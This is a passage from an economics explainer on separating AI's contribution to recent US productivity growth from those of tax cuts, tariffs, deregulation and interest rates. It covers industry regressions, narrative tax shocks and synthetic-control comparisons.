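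Suppose AI had nevertheless raised productivity across these firms by 1.5% over those years, or 0.5 points a year. If all the gain came from the remaining tenth of firms, and these were of average size, their productivity would have risen by 15%. A few firms may have managed that, but it is a large average gain for the whole group. Executives could also have missed small gains spread across many employees, and employees in other surveys did report clear time savings.

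The same executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, or nearly 0.5 points a year. That would be more than half of the national pickup since 2022. Managers' optimism is not evidence of a gain, but researchers can check the forecast against later surveys.

US finance chiefs expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, according to a summary from the Japanese research institute RIETI. An effect this small would be hard to see in national statistics. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* distinguishes the productivity gains that finance chiefs report from the gains that their revenue figures imply, which helps check their judgement.

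Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI for more purposes also performed better, but this may be because well-run firms both use AI more widely and perform better. Even when AI does help a firm, the firm's gain can overstate the country's, because the firm may have taken customers from its rivals. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found this in France, where firms that bought industrial robots hired more people, but their competitors cut so many jobs that employment in the industry fell.

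### The missing intercept

Suppose that industries exposed to AI produce 40% of output and that their productivity growth rises by 1.5 points, while growth in the other industries rises by 0.5 points. National productivity growth then rises by 0.9 points (0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5). Because the exposed industries sped up by one point more than the others, the regression estimate of AI's contribution is 0.4 points (0.4 × 1.0). The remaining 0.5 points are common to all industries, so we cannot use this comparison to identify their cause.

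Economists call this common part the missing intercept, after α in the regression. Treating it as unrelated to AI is an assumption, and the same data are consistent with very different estimates of how much of it AI caused. Each row of the table would produce exactly the growth rates in the example.

| Acceleration without AI, all industries | AI's effect on exposed industries | AI's effect on other industries | AI's national contribution |
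|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

In the second row, AI also helps industries with low exposure scores, perhaps because their office staff use chatbots or because shareholders' spending keeps shops and restaurants busy. In the third, data centres drive up interest rates and compete for electricians, which slows other industries. Every row gives a regression slope of one point, so estimating the slope more precisely, with more industries or better data, does not help to choose between them.

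The intercept can have the opposite sign from the slope. In Highfill and Samuels's data, the simple average of labour productivity growth across the 61 industries fell from about 1.5% before 2022 to 0.6% in 2022–23, while AI-intensive industries had a relative gain of 1.3 percentage points. An analyst who turned that gain into a national contribution would have credited AI with an acceleration that, on this measure, did not happen.

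### Adding tariffs, expensing and deregulation

The same regression can include policies, provided that each one affects industries differently:

Δgᵢ = α + β₁AIᵢ + β₂Tariffᵢ + β₃Expensingᵢ + β₄Deregulationᵢ + eᵢ

An industry's tariff exposure is the sum of the tariff increases on its imported inputs, each weighted by that input's share of the industry's costs. Its exposure to expensing depends on how much it spends on long-lived equipment, which gains most from the tax break. Researchers can measure deregulation by counting the binding rules that agencies have removed. The RegData dataset counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and links them to industries.

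Each cause's contribution is its slope multiplied by the economy's average exposure to it, with industries weighted by output. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Cause | Average exposure | Slope | Contribution, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.3 of tasks | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Tariffs | 2% of costs | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Expensing | 2% saving on investment | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Deregulation | 5% of rules removed | 0.02 | 0.1 |
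| Common to all industries | | | 0.2 |
| Total acceleration | | | 0.9 |

The part of the acceleration common to all industries remains unexplained, and the comparison also leaves each policy's economy-wide effect unidentified (its own "missing intercept"). For example, tariffs may slow the whole economy by raising the general price level, while raising measured productivity in the industries that respond by cutting hours.

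A regression of productivity growth on AI exposure gives the wrong slope if it omits another cause of growth that is correlated with exposure. Suppose AI adds 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth in fully exposed industries, and that in 2021 these industries had 4% more staff than they needed, while unexposed industries had 2% more. Shedding a 1% surplus over four years adds about 0.25 points a year to productivity growth, so shedding the extra 2% adds about 0.5 points to the exposed industries' lead. A regression that doesn't control for surplus staff would put AI's effect at about 1.5 points.

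Tariffs can bias the result the other way. If they cost unexposed industries 3% and exposed industries 1%, and each 1% of cost leads firms to raise measured productivity by 0.2 points, the unexposed industries gain an extra 0.4 points of measured productivity. The regression would then put AI's effect at 0.6 instead of 1. Brookings lists tariffs, pandemic over-hiring, remote work and reliance on immigrant workers as possible confounders.

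Including the other cause removes the bias, but if the two exposures are closely related, the regression cannot separate their effects precisely. A correlation of 0.5 between the exposures raises the standard error of each slope by about 15% compared with uncorrelated exposures, and a correlation of 0.9 more than doubles it. The total effect of the two causes may still be fairly clear when the division between them is not, and an analyst should then report only the total.

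Changes in the tax treatment of research may confound this comparison. From 2022, companies had to spread deductions for research and software development over several years, and the 2025 tax law restored immediate deduction for domestic work. Software companies are both highly exposed to AI and heavily affected by the tax change, so their productivity growth could have sped up after 2025 for either reason.

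Some controls remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. If AI produced gains by leading firms to buy computers, controlling for an industry's computer spending would remove those gains from the estimate. Controls should therefore describe industries as they were before AI arrived.

### When exposure scores give a valid comparison

An industry's task score is a shift-share measure. It weights each occupation's score (the shift) by that occupation's share of the industry's workforce (the share). Economists have long used such measures to study trade, immigration and local spending, and have worked out when they give valid estimates.

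Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Isaac Sorkin and Henry Swift showed in 2020 that the estimate is valid if the shares are unrelated to other causes of the change. For AI, this requires that industries with many programmers, accountants and clerks would have sped up as much as other industries if AI had never arrived. This is hard to believe, because many of the exposed industries also moved to remote work and hired heavily in 2021. Their paper shows how to calculate which shares matter most to an estimate, so researchers can check the earlier trends of the industries concerned.

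Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel showed in 2022 that the shares need not meet this condition if the shifts are as good as random. An occupation's AI score would have to be unrelated to everything else affecting the occupation. There must also be many shifts, with none dominating. Suppose three occupations each make up 20% of the weight in a study and forty others make up 1% each. The squared weights sum to 0.124, and dividing 1 by that gives the equivalent of about eight equally weighted occupations. With so few, chance could strongly affect the result even if the scores were random.

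Shift-share studies also tend to overstate their precision. Industries as different as insurance and publishing respond to the same hidden shocks if they employ similar workers, but standard formulas treat them as independent evidence. In 2019, Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales assigned randomly generated shocks to American industries and checked whether these appeared to affect local employment. A sound test at the 5% level should find a false effect 5% of the time, but the usual tests found one up to 55% of the time.

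In the earlier example, the slope's standard error was 0.4 points with 60 industries. If those industries amounted to only eight independent groups, the standard error would be about 1.1 points. The positive links between AI exposure and productivity are therefore probably less certain than their published significance levels imply, and Luck's null result would rule out less than it seems to.

### How local estimates became national ones

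In a 2013 paper on the China trade shock, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets with different exposure to Chinese imports. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Imports rose by about $1,800 per worker between 2000 and 2007, which implies a fall of 1.1 points. They attributed only about half of the import growth to changes in China, so they credited China with roughly 0.5 points, a quarter of the national decline. This calculation assumes that imports had no effect on places without exposure. Their later work with Acemoglu and Brendan Price put total losses at 2.0 million to 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011. Using a model in which workers move and other industries expand, Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro estimated that 0.55 million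 manufacturing jobs were lost from 2000 to 2007, with a small gain for the country as a whole. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel found that the local estimate fell by more than half once they allowed manufacturing-heavy areas to decline faster in the 2000s for other reasons. The finding that exposed places lost factory jobs has held up well, but the estimated national total depends on the model.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that between 1990 and 2007 each extra industrial robot reduced employment by about six workers in the area that installed it. To get a national figure, they used a model in which other areas buy the cheaper goods that robots make. This lowered the estimated loss to about 3.3 workers per robot, or roughly 400,000 jobs. Adding up the local effects would have nearly doubled that figure. Graetz and Michaels studied productivity, which makes their paper a closer parallel to AI. They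 compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and estimated that robots added 0.36 points a year to labour productivity growth. They got this figure by multiplying the estimated relationship between robot use and productivity growth across industries by the actual increase in robots. This assumes that robots had no common effect on all industries, which the data could not test, and the same problem arises with AI.

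**The 2009 stimulus.** Congress spent much of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act through formulas that gave some states more money for reasons unrelated to how badly the recession had hit them. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich concluded in a 2019 review that an extra dollar of spending in one state raised its output by about $1.80 relative to others. The effect of national spending can be larger because less of the money leaks out to other places, but it can also be smaller because the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates in response. Interest rates were near zero in 2009 and the Federal Reserve did not want to raise them, so Chodorow-Reich argued that the national effect was about $1.70 or more. Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated a similar local effect of about $1.50 from military spending, and showed that it is compatible with a much smaller national effect when the central bank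 raises rates in response. The Federal Reserve raised its rate in September 2026, so a comparison of counties with and without data centres would probably overstate how much the buildout adds to national output.

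## Estimating policy's share from documented policy changes

Comparing industries or states cannot give the full national effect of a tax cut or a tariff, because it leaves the missing intercept unknown. Economists can instead look at what happened to the whole economy after similar policies in the past. But governments often change policy because the economy is already changing. Suppose growth is heading for one percentage point below normal, Congress passes a tax cut that adds one point, and growth turns out normal. A statistician who sees a tax cut followed by normal growth could easily conclude that the cut did nothing.

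Narrative identification uses documents from the time to pick out policy shocks, meaning changes that were not a response to the state of the economy.

### Sorting tax laws by motive

The best-known example is *The Macroeconomic Effects of Tax Changes* by Christina Romer and David Romer (2007). The Romers read presidential speeches, Treasury reports and congressional committee reports from 1947 to 2006 and found 49 laws and administrative actions that significantly changed how much tax people owed. Because many took effect in stages, there were 104 separate quarterly changes, which the Romers sorted by motive.

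| Main motive | Example | Used to estimate the effect of taxes? |
|---|---|---|
| Counter a slump or a boom | 1975 tax cut | No |
| Pay for new spending | 1965 payroll tax rise for Medicare | No |
| Reduce an inherited deficit | 1993 tax rise | Yes |
| Raise long-run growth or shrink government | 1981 tax cut | Yes |

Tax rises that pay for new spending can't be used as shocks because the spending itself raises output. The Romers counted 65 of the 104 changes as shocks. Where a law had mixed motives, they split it. George W. Bush proposed the 2001 tax cut during the 2000 campaign, when the economy was growing normally, but the final law included an immediate rebate because a recession threatened. The Romers left out the rebate and kept the cuts that took effect from 2002.

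They measured each change by its expected revenue as a share of GDP and dated it to the quarter in which taxes actually changed. Then they estimated this equation:

Δyₜ = a + b₀Tₜ + b₁Tₜ₋₁ + … + b₁₂Tₜ₋₁₂ + eₜ

Δyₜ is GDP growth in quarter *t*, Tₜ is the tax change in that quarter, and eₜ covers everything else. Adding up the *b*s gives the tax change's effect on the level of output. If the first four *b*s were −0.1, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, a tax rise of 1% of GDP would leave output 0.9% lower three quarters later.

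The Romers found that output changed little at first, fell most between the third and ninth quarters, and was 3.0% lower after ten. When they used the usual measure, total tax revenue adjusted only for the business cycle, the effect was 1.1%, so sorting tax changes by motive nearly tripled the estimate.

The 3% estimate has a range of 1.3% to 4.7%, two standard errors either side. Leaving out the large 1948 tax cut, which preceded the Korean War boom, lowers the estimate to 2.2%, and using only data after 1980 gives 2.3%. The post-1980 figure is the better guide to a law passed in 2025. The Romers also found no loss of output after tax increases meant to reduce a deficit, though there were too few of these to be sure.

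Politicians may misstate their motives. If they cite a slump to justify a tax cut they wanted anyway, the Romers only discard a usable case. The problem is more serious if candidates who promise tax cuts win more often when the economy is weak, because a normal recovery would then look like an effect of the cut. The Romers checked for this by controlling for earlier growth, and the estimate barely changed.

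### Monetary shocks, instruments and local projections

The Romers had already built a similar series for interest rates. They took the rate changes the Federal Reserve intended between 1969 and 1996, removed the part that its own forecasts of growth and inflation predicted, and treated the remainder as the shock. In their 2004 paper, an unexpected rise of one percentage point lowered industrial production by about 4% after two years. Olivier Coibion later showed that the size of this effect depended heavily on a few unusual years around 1980.

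A documented list of shocks contains errors, since officials may misjudge how much revenue a law will cost. Karel Mertens and Morten Ravn therefore use the list as an instrument, to isolate the part of actual tax changes that came from policy. If tax revenue falls by 0.8% of GDP and output rises by 1.6% after a legislated cut of 1% of GDP, the multiplier is 1.6 divided by 0.8, meaning that output rises by $2 for each dollar of lost revenue. Random errors in the list shrink both estimates in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same.

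In this example, revenue fell by less than the legislated amount because a stronger economy generates more tax revenue. The multiplier is therefore 2 per dollar of revenue actually lost but 1.6 per dollar of the legislated cut. An analyst who knows only a law's official cost should use 1.6.

In a 2013 paper, Mertens and Ravn applied the approach separately to personal and corporate income taxes. They found that cutting the average personal tax rate by one percentage point raised GDP per person by up to 1.8%, compared with 0.6% for the corporate rate. Corporate taxes raise much less revenue, so the effect per dollar of tax cut can still be larger for corporate taxes.

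Local projections trace a shock's effect over time by running a separate regression for each horizon. To find the effect after eight quarters, the researcher regresses growth over the next eight quarters on today's shock. The method does not force the response into any particular shape, but estimates at neighbouring horizons can jump around.

### A tax cut of 0.5% of GDP

To apply these estimates to 2025 and 2026, an analyst records why policymakers made each change, how large it was, when people learned of it, and when it began to affect them.

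| Measure | Main reason | First known | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the 2017 tax cuts | Prevent a tax rise | 2024 campaign | No change in taxes |
| New cuts in the 2025 tax law | Campaign promises, long-run growth | 2024 campaign | July 2025, partly backdated |
| Tariffs | Bring back factories, raise revenue | 2024 campaign, sizes in 2025 | From spring 2025 |
| Deregulation | Smaller government | January 2025 order | Rule by rule |
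| Interest-rate cuts | Weak hiring | Around each meeting | Late 2025 |

The reason for a policy change determines the right counterfactual. The new tax cuts would not have happened without the campaign promises, so their whole effect belongs to policy. When the Federal Reserve cuts rates to offset weak hiring, an analyst who credits it with the growth it restored must also list the weak hiring as a cause that reduced growth.

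Much of the 2025 law does not count toward the size of the tax cut, because the Romers excluded laws that merely extend existing taxes. Suppose the new provisions cut taxes by 0.5% of GDP, or about $165 billion a year. With a multiplier of 3, output would be 1.5% higher after about three years, which adds 0.5 points a year to growth. With a multiplier of 1, the tax cut would add about 0.17 points a year.

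If growth sped up by 0.9 points, the size of the productivity pickup since 2022, the tax cut would explain more than half of the acceleration under the higher estimate and less than a fifth under the lower one. That would leave 0.4 or 0.73 points for AI and everything else. But these estimates are for GDP, and part of the extra output would come from extra hours worked. If hours rose by three quarters as much as output, as Gordon assumed for the 1990s, the cut would add only 0.04 to 0.13 points a year to productivity growth.

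Averaging over three years also hides the timing. *The Near Term Growth Impact of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* (Karel Mertens, 2018) applies six published models to the 2017 tax law, which cut taxes by about 1.1% of GDP. The table scales the results down to a tax cut of 0.5% of GDP and shows them in percentage points of GDP growth.

| Model | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
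| Romer and Romer's method (highest total) | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.25 |
| Average of six models | 0.55 | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Caldara and Kamps (lowest total) | 0.39 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.35 |

On average, the tax cut adds about 0.4 points less to growth in its second year than in its first. President Trump signed the law in July 2025, so its second year began just as growth jumped in the summer of 2026. The law backdated several deductions to the start of 2025, so taxpayers received some of the money as refunds in spring 2026. But those refunds fit strong growth in the second quarter better than a further acceleration in the third.

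In a study of past tax changes, Cooper Howes found that investment incentives and cuts in marginal rates raised output most. The 2025 law made expensing permanent, but it also spent heavily on deductions for tips, overtime and older people, so an average multiplier from past laws may be too high for those deductions.

### How anticipation distorts the estimates

People often react to a policy before it begins. *Evaluating the Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act*, in the 2019 Economic Report of the President, describes an example. In late 2017 Congress was about to cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and to let companies deduct new equipment immediately, with the deduction backdated to September. A company that bought a $100 million machine before the end of the year could save $35 million in tax but only $21 million if it waited. Equipment investment jumped in the fourth quarter.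 A researcher who dated the law to January 2018 would treat this investment as part of the baseline and understate the law's effect.

If companies know that a tax cut will lower the rate on their profits next year, they may postpone production until then. Output dips before the cut and rebounds after it, which makes the cut look more powerful than it was. Mertens and Ravn therefore excluded tax changes that took effect long after they passed, and found that a cut of 1% of GDP raised output by at most about 2%.

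To test whether output responds when a tax law passes or when taxes actually change, the Romers included both dates. Output responded mostly to the actual change, by 3.0%. News of a future tax rise had a small positive effect that could be due to chance. Their test cannot detect reactions before a law passed, so it would miss any reaction to promises a candidate made a year or more earlier.

### The dispute over the 2017 tax law

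The 2017 law is a test of these multipliers because economists published forecasts before seeing the results. CBO expected the law to raise GDP by 0.3% in 2018, and seven other forecasts ranged from 0.1% to 0.8%, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2019 report *The Economic Effects of the 2017 Tax Revision*. Forecasts from models based on past tax changes were higher. Mertens's six averaged 1.2 points of extra growth in 2018, and Howes predicted an extra 1.4 to 2.3 points a year through 2020.

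US growth rose in 2018, and the White House attributed 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points of that year's growth to the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act. Other analysts found that the law had almost no effect. The estimates differed mainly because they assumed different growth rates without the law.

| Baseline | Growth without the law, % | Actual growth used, % | Credited to the law, points |
|---|---|---|---|
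| White House, trend since 2009 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| White House, statistical forecast | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| CBO forecast of June 2017 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| CBO forecast of April 2018, calendar year | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| CBO forecast of April 2018, fourth quarter to fourth quarter | 2.85 | 2.97 | 0.1 |

The last row comes from the Tax Foundation's *Comments on Congressional Research's Preliminary Analysis of the TCJA*, a defence of the law by a think tank that favours lower taxes. The White House figure of 3.2% was the pace of growth in the first three quarters of 2018, and growth slowed at the end of the year.

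Between June 2017 and April 2018, CBO raised its forecast of growth without the tax law by about 0.8 percentage points, partly because a February 2018 budget deal increased government spending. The White House subtracted an older forecast or a simple trend from actual growth, which credited the tax law with everything else that had improved. In *Economic Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* (2025), the Congressional Research Service attributed about half of the pickup from 2017 to 2018 to government spending. Using the White House's method for 2026 would attribute the effects of tax refunds and war spending to AI.

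The historical multipliers predict too much growth for 2018. Adding Mertens's 1.2 points to CBO's baseline of 2.7% gives 3.9%, a full point above actual growth. Four interest-rate increases and the first tariffs on China may have offset some of the law's effect that year. Howes's forecast is even further off, since it implies that the economy would have grown by only 0.6% to 1.5% without the law. In June 2019, before later revisions, the Dallas Fed still put the models' average at about one point for 2018.

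The Congressional Research Service also checked whether investment rose where the law favoured it most. It estimated that the law cut the cost of using buildings and other structures by 11.7% and of equipment by 2.7%, but raised the cost of research and development by 3.4%. In 2018 investment in intellectual property, which includes research, grew by 7.7%, equipment by 7.5% and structures by 5.0%, almost the reverse of the predicted order. Republican staff criticised the report, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Overview of Congressional Research Services Paper R45736* called it "concerning". The White House made the better counterargument that, within equipment, the types whose cost fell furthest below forecast also had the strongest investment relative to forecast.

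Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar, Eric Zwick and a co-author later used tax returns to compare companies that received large and small tax cuts, then used a model to estimate the national effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, they estimated that the law raised corporate investment by 10.2% by 2019. Corporate investment in equipment and structures rose only 6.1% from 2017 to 2019, so the estimate implies that it would have fallen by about 4% without the law. The service considered such a fall unlikely in a growing economy and, after changing several assumptions, lowered the estimate to 4.5%.

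A fall is less implausible than the service suggests. Some evidence suggests that investment did not grow at all in S corporations, which pay no corporate income tax and so missed the largest cut. Even if the 10.2% is right, its effect on GDP is small. In the four economists' model, the business provisions eventually raise GDP by about 0.9%, adding roughly 0.1 percentage points a year to growth for ten years. The White House had predicted a long-run gain of 2% to 4%. Over the first decade, the model implies a multiplier of about two thirds, though it leaves out the extra demand that tax cuts create.

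Comparing states gives a somewhat higher figure. Anil Kumar, in *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Create Jobs and Stimulate Growth?*, found that an income tax cut equal to 1% of GDP raised growth by nearly 1.5 percentage points over two years, with wide uncertainty. A later version put the multiplier at 1.25. Because the estimate relies on differences between states, it misses any national effect of higher interest rates. The Congressional Research Service also suspects that low-tax states were already adding workers faster.

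The evidence since 2017 supports a multiplier between about two thirds and 1.25. A tax cut of 0.5% of GDP would then add 0.1 to 0.2 points a year to growth over three years. That is much less than the 0.5 points implied by the Romers' headline estimate, so more of any acceleration would need another explanation.

### The 2009 stimulus forecasts

In January 2009 Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, who were about to join the Obama administration, published a forecast that unemployment would peak at about 8% with its planned stimulus and 9% without it. Unemployment was already above 8% in February, when Congress passed the stimulus, and peaked at 10%. Critics concluded that the stimulus had failed or made things worse.

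The forecast supports neither conclusion, because the baseline was wrong. Romer and Bernstein wrote before the first GDP estimate for the last quarter of 2008. That estimate showed output shrinking at a 3.8% rate, and BEA now puts the rate at more than 8%. If the economy was already much weaker than they assumed, unemployment could exceed 9% even if the stimulus worked as promised.

Romer and Bernstein assumed that a permanent tax cut of 1% of GDP would raise output by about 1%, and that an equal increase in government purchases would raise it by about 1.6%. They used these figures, which were in line with the models of the Federal Reserve and private forecasters, instead of the multiplier of 3 from Romer's own research. John Cogan, John Taylor and co-authors ran the stimulus plan through a newer model and found effects only about a sixth as large by the end of 2010. CBO's final estimate,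 made after the outcome was known, was that the stimulus raised GDP in 2010 by between 0.7% and 4.1%, a roughly sixfold range.

The 2009 stimulus was a response to a recession, so it would not count as a shock in the Romers' series. Most later research on the stimulus instead compares states that received different amounts.

### Tariffs

Tariffs are taxes, and the 2025 increase had little to do with the business cycle. The average rate rose by 7.5 points, and goods imports are about a tenth of GDP, so importers' tax bill rose by roughly 0.75% of GDP. If tariffs affect growth as other taxes do, this would more than offset a tax cut of 0.5% of GDP. An analyst who counts the tax law but ignores tariffs can therefore conclude that fiscal policy raised growth when it lowered it.

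The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 provide direct evidence of a policy change's economic effects. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that foreign sellers barely lowered their prices, so Americans paid almost the whole cost. Pablo Fajgelbaum and co-authors put the loss to buyers of imports at $51 billion, or 0.27% of GDP. Tariff revenue and gains to protected producers reduced the net loss to 0.04% of GDP. The net figure assumes that workers and factories stay fully employed, so it leaves out any fall in demand. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce found that manufacturers lost more jobs from costlier inputs and foreign retaliation than they gained from protection.

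The 2025 tariffs are much larger, and forecasts of their effects differ in what they include. In June 2025, CBO estimated that the tariffs then in place would lower output by 0.6% by 2035, or about 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. The Budget Lab at Yale included the short-run fall in spending and estimated that tariffs would lower growth by about half a percentage point in both 2025 and 2026.

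The tariff shock is also harder to date than in 2018. Reuters reports that the administration plans to use other laws to replace the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down, so the size of the shock keeps changing. If tariffs are still reducing growth by 0.06 to 0.5 points, an analyst has to add that amount back to measured growth before estimating how much came from other causes.

### Deregulation

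Economists have much less evidence on deregulation. Most studies use RegData's word counts, which treat a cheap rule and an expensive one alike. If a company faces ten record-keeping rules that cost it $1 million a year each and one emissions rule that costs it $5 billion a year, removing the ten cuts the number of rules by 91% but the cost by only 0.2%. Word counts also miss changes in enforcement and faster permits, which may matter more to a company than the text of the rules.

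Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok used this data to test whether regulation explains the long decline in American business start-ups and job turnover. Neither had fallen more in heavily regulated industries than in others, which is evidence against a large effect. But Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto, using the same data in a model of investment, estimated that regulation had slowed growth by 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980. Such different answers suggest that the results depend mostly on the choice of model. The two studies also measure different things, and regulation could reduce investment by large companies without changing the number of start-ups.

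In a January 2026 speech as a Federal Reserve governor, Stephen Miran argued that deregulation was having a large effect on what the economy can produce, and that the central bank should therefore keep interest rates lower. He expected about 30% of federal regulatory restrictions to be gone by 2030, taking around half a percentage point a year off inflation. His argument depends on the number of restrictions being a good measure of their cost.

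Miran's case also has a timing problem. Few repeals begun in 2025 could have raised output much by the summer of 2026, because repealing a rule usually takes a year or more of drafting and public comment, and lawsuits often follow. The first Trump administration's own economists estimated that its deregulation added less than 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2018. A reasonable range for deregulation's contribution to growth in 2026 is 0 to 0.1 points, until someone finds faster growth in the industries that lost the most costly rules.

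### Interest rates and the Federal Reserve's view of AI

The Federal Reserve cut its rate by 0.75 points in late 2025. If it would normally have cut by 0.5 points given its forecasts, the shock was 0.25 points. The Romers' estimate implies that a shock of this size raises industrial production by about 1% after two years. GDP usually moves a third to a half as much, so it would rise by 0.3% to 0.5%, adding about 0.2 points a year to growth. Most of the effect would come in 2026 and 2027, while the September 2026 rate increase would mostly affect 2027 and 2028.

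Nobody can yet calculate the monetary policy shock for recent decisions from the Federal Reserve's staff forecasts, because the Fed publishes them only after about five years. Researchers instead use the movement in interest-rate futures in the half hour around each announcement to measure how much the decision surprised investors. This measure is less accurate if investors also read a surprise rate increase as a sign that the Fed knows the economy is strong, as they may.

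If staff forecasts show lower inflation because of AI, a lower interest rate is the normal response, and the method does not count it as a shock. But if Warsh keeps rates low because he is more optimistic about AI than the staff are, the method counts the difference as a monetary shock. An analyst would then credit monetary policy with growth that would not have happened without AI.

The effect of the Federal Reserve's response to AI also counts toward AI's contribution to growth. If the AI buildout would add 0.6 percentage points to growth at unchanged interest rates but prompts a rate increase that subtracts 0.2, AI's contribution is 0.4 points. Listing the rate increase as a separate policy overstates both AI's contribution and the harm from monetary policy.

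### A list of AI shocks

Researchers could try to build a similar series for AI, using dated events that changed what the technology could do or how much of it firms could buy. Similar work exists for other technologies. Michelle Alexopoulos counted new technical books to date when inventions reached the market, and found that output and productivity rose afterwards. Leonid Kogan and co-authors valued patents by how much a company's share price moved when the company received them.

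The Romers' method is poorly suited to model releases, the obvious events to use for AI. Companies release models when they have raised enough money and expect enough customers, which is more likely in a strong economy. The Romers had 226 quarters of data and 65 usable tax changes, but only 16 quarters have passed since ChatGPT appeared. The Romers' equation with twelve lags has 14 coefficients to estimate. Releases also come so close together that the delayed effect of one would overlap with that of the next.

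Anticipation is a larger problem for AI than for taxes. Suppose a successful new model would add $100 billion to a company's value, and investors already think success is 90% likely. On release day the company's market value rises by only $10 billion, so a series built from share price movements would record a tenth of the model's effect on value. Spending may have risen a year earlier, when investors first expected the model and the company ordered chips for it, and productivity may not rise until a year after the release, when customers have learned to use it. Some firms may also delay buying software because they expect a better version soon, which lowers measured investment before the release and raises it afterwards.

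Patents are not much better, since AI companies keep many of their methods secret and much of the value comes from scale. Chip supply is more promising, because some interruptions are unrelated to American demand. If an earthquake closed a Taiwanese chip plant for three months, researchers could compare data-centre investment and growth with forecasts made the day before. They could then estimate how much the economy depends on the buildout in the short run, but they would learn little about how much AI already in use adds to productivity.

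## Comparing the United States with a synthetic control

Economists can also compare the United States with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries that together followed the same path before the event being studied. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect.

Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal devised the method in 2003 to measure what terrorism had cost the Basque Country. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller then applied it to the large tobacco control programme that California launched in 1988. Their synthetic California was a weighted average of other states, with Utah and Nevada making up more than half the weight, and its cigarette sales had followed California's until 1988. By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic California.

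### How the weights work

Let y₁ₜ be output in the treated country in period *t*, and yⱼₜ output in donor country *j*. The analyst picks the weights wⱼ that make this sum, taken over the periods before the event, as small as possible:

Σₜ (y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼyⱼₜ)²

No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. They stay fixed after the event, and the estimated effect in period *t* is y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼyⱼₜ. Researchers often match other characteristics, such as investment's share of GDP.

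In this invented example, the average of two donors matches country A exactly for four years. The event happens at the end of year 4.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 102 | 105 | 107 | 111 | 115 |
| Donor B | 100 | 103 | 107 | 110 | 113 | 117 |
| Donor C | 100 | 101 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 107 |
| Synthetic A | 100 | 102 | 105 | 107 | 109 | 112 |
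| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The rules on weights keep the synthetic control's growth between that of its slowest and fastest donors. This prevents extreme extrapolation, but no set of weights can match a country that has been growing faster than every donor.

### Could the gap be chance?

Countries drift apart even when nothing special has happened, so the analyst needs to know how large a gap is normal. The usual test is to repeat the calculation for each donor as if it were the treated country, then rank all the gaps.

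With 20 donors there are 21 gaps, including the treated country's. If the event had no effect and every country was equally likely to have the largest gap, the treated country would rank first one time in 21. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, however large the gap. If one donor has a larger gap, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With only the other six G7 members as donors, the p-value cannot fall below 1/7, or about 0.14.

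Donors that are hard to match have large gaps for that reason alone, so Abadie and colleagues compare each gap after the event with the gap before it. Suppose one donor is typically 2% away from its synthetic version before the event and 4% away afterwards, while the treated country goes from 0.5% to 2%. The treated country's gap is smaller, but it is stronger evidence of an effect because it quadrupled while the donor's doubled. California's gap grew by a larger factor than that of any of its 38 donor states, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026.

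A poor match before the event is a more serious problem. If the best mix of donors was already growing half a percentage point a year more slowly than the United States, the United States will be about 2% ahead after four years even if the event did nothing. An analyst can subtract the earlier difference in growth, but must then assume it would have continued.

Analysts also make many choices, including which countries to allow as donors, how far back to start, and whether to match every earlier year or only a few. In 2020, Bruno Ferman, Cristine Pinto and Vitor Possebom simulated events that had no effect and found that a researcher who tried several common versions of the method could get a "significant" result from at least one of them well over 5% of the time. With five independent versions, each tested at the 5% level, the chance would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Real versions share data, so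 the true figure is lower. They recommend reporting results from many versions instead of one.

*Measuring the Regional Economic Cost of Brexit* (Alabrese, Edenhofer and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate synthetic control from each of 31 combinations of donors, drawn from European regions, US states and three groups of countries. It weights the 31 results by how well each synthetic control predicts the years up to 2015 when Brexit is assumed to have happened in the early 2010s. The best predictor gets about 22% of the weight and the top five get about 71%. In the quarterly data, the donors that fitted best before the referendum were not the ones that predicted best, so a close fit alone is a weak reason to trust a synthetic control.

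### Brexit

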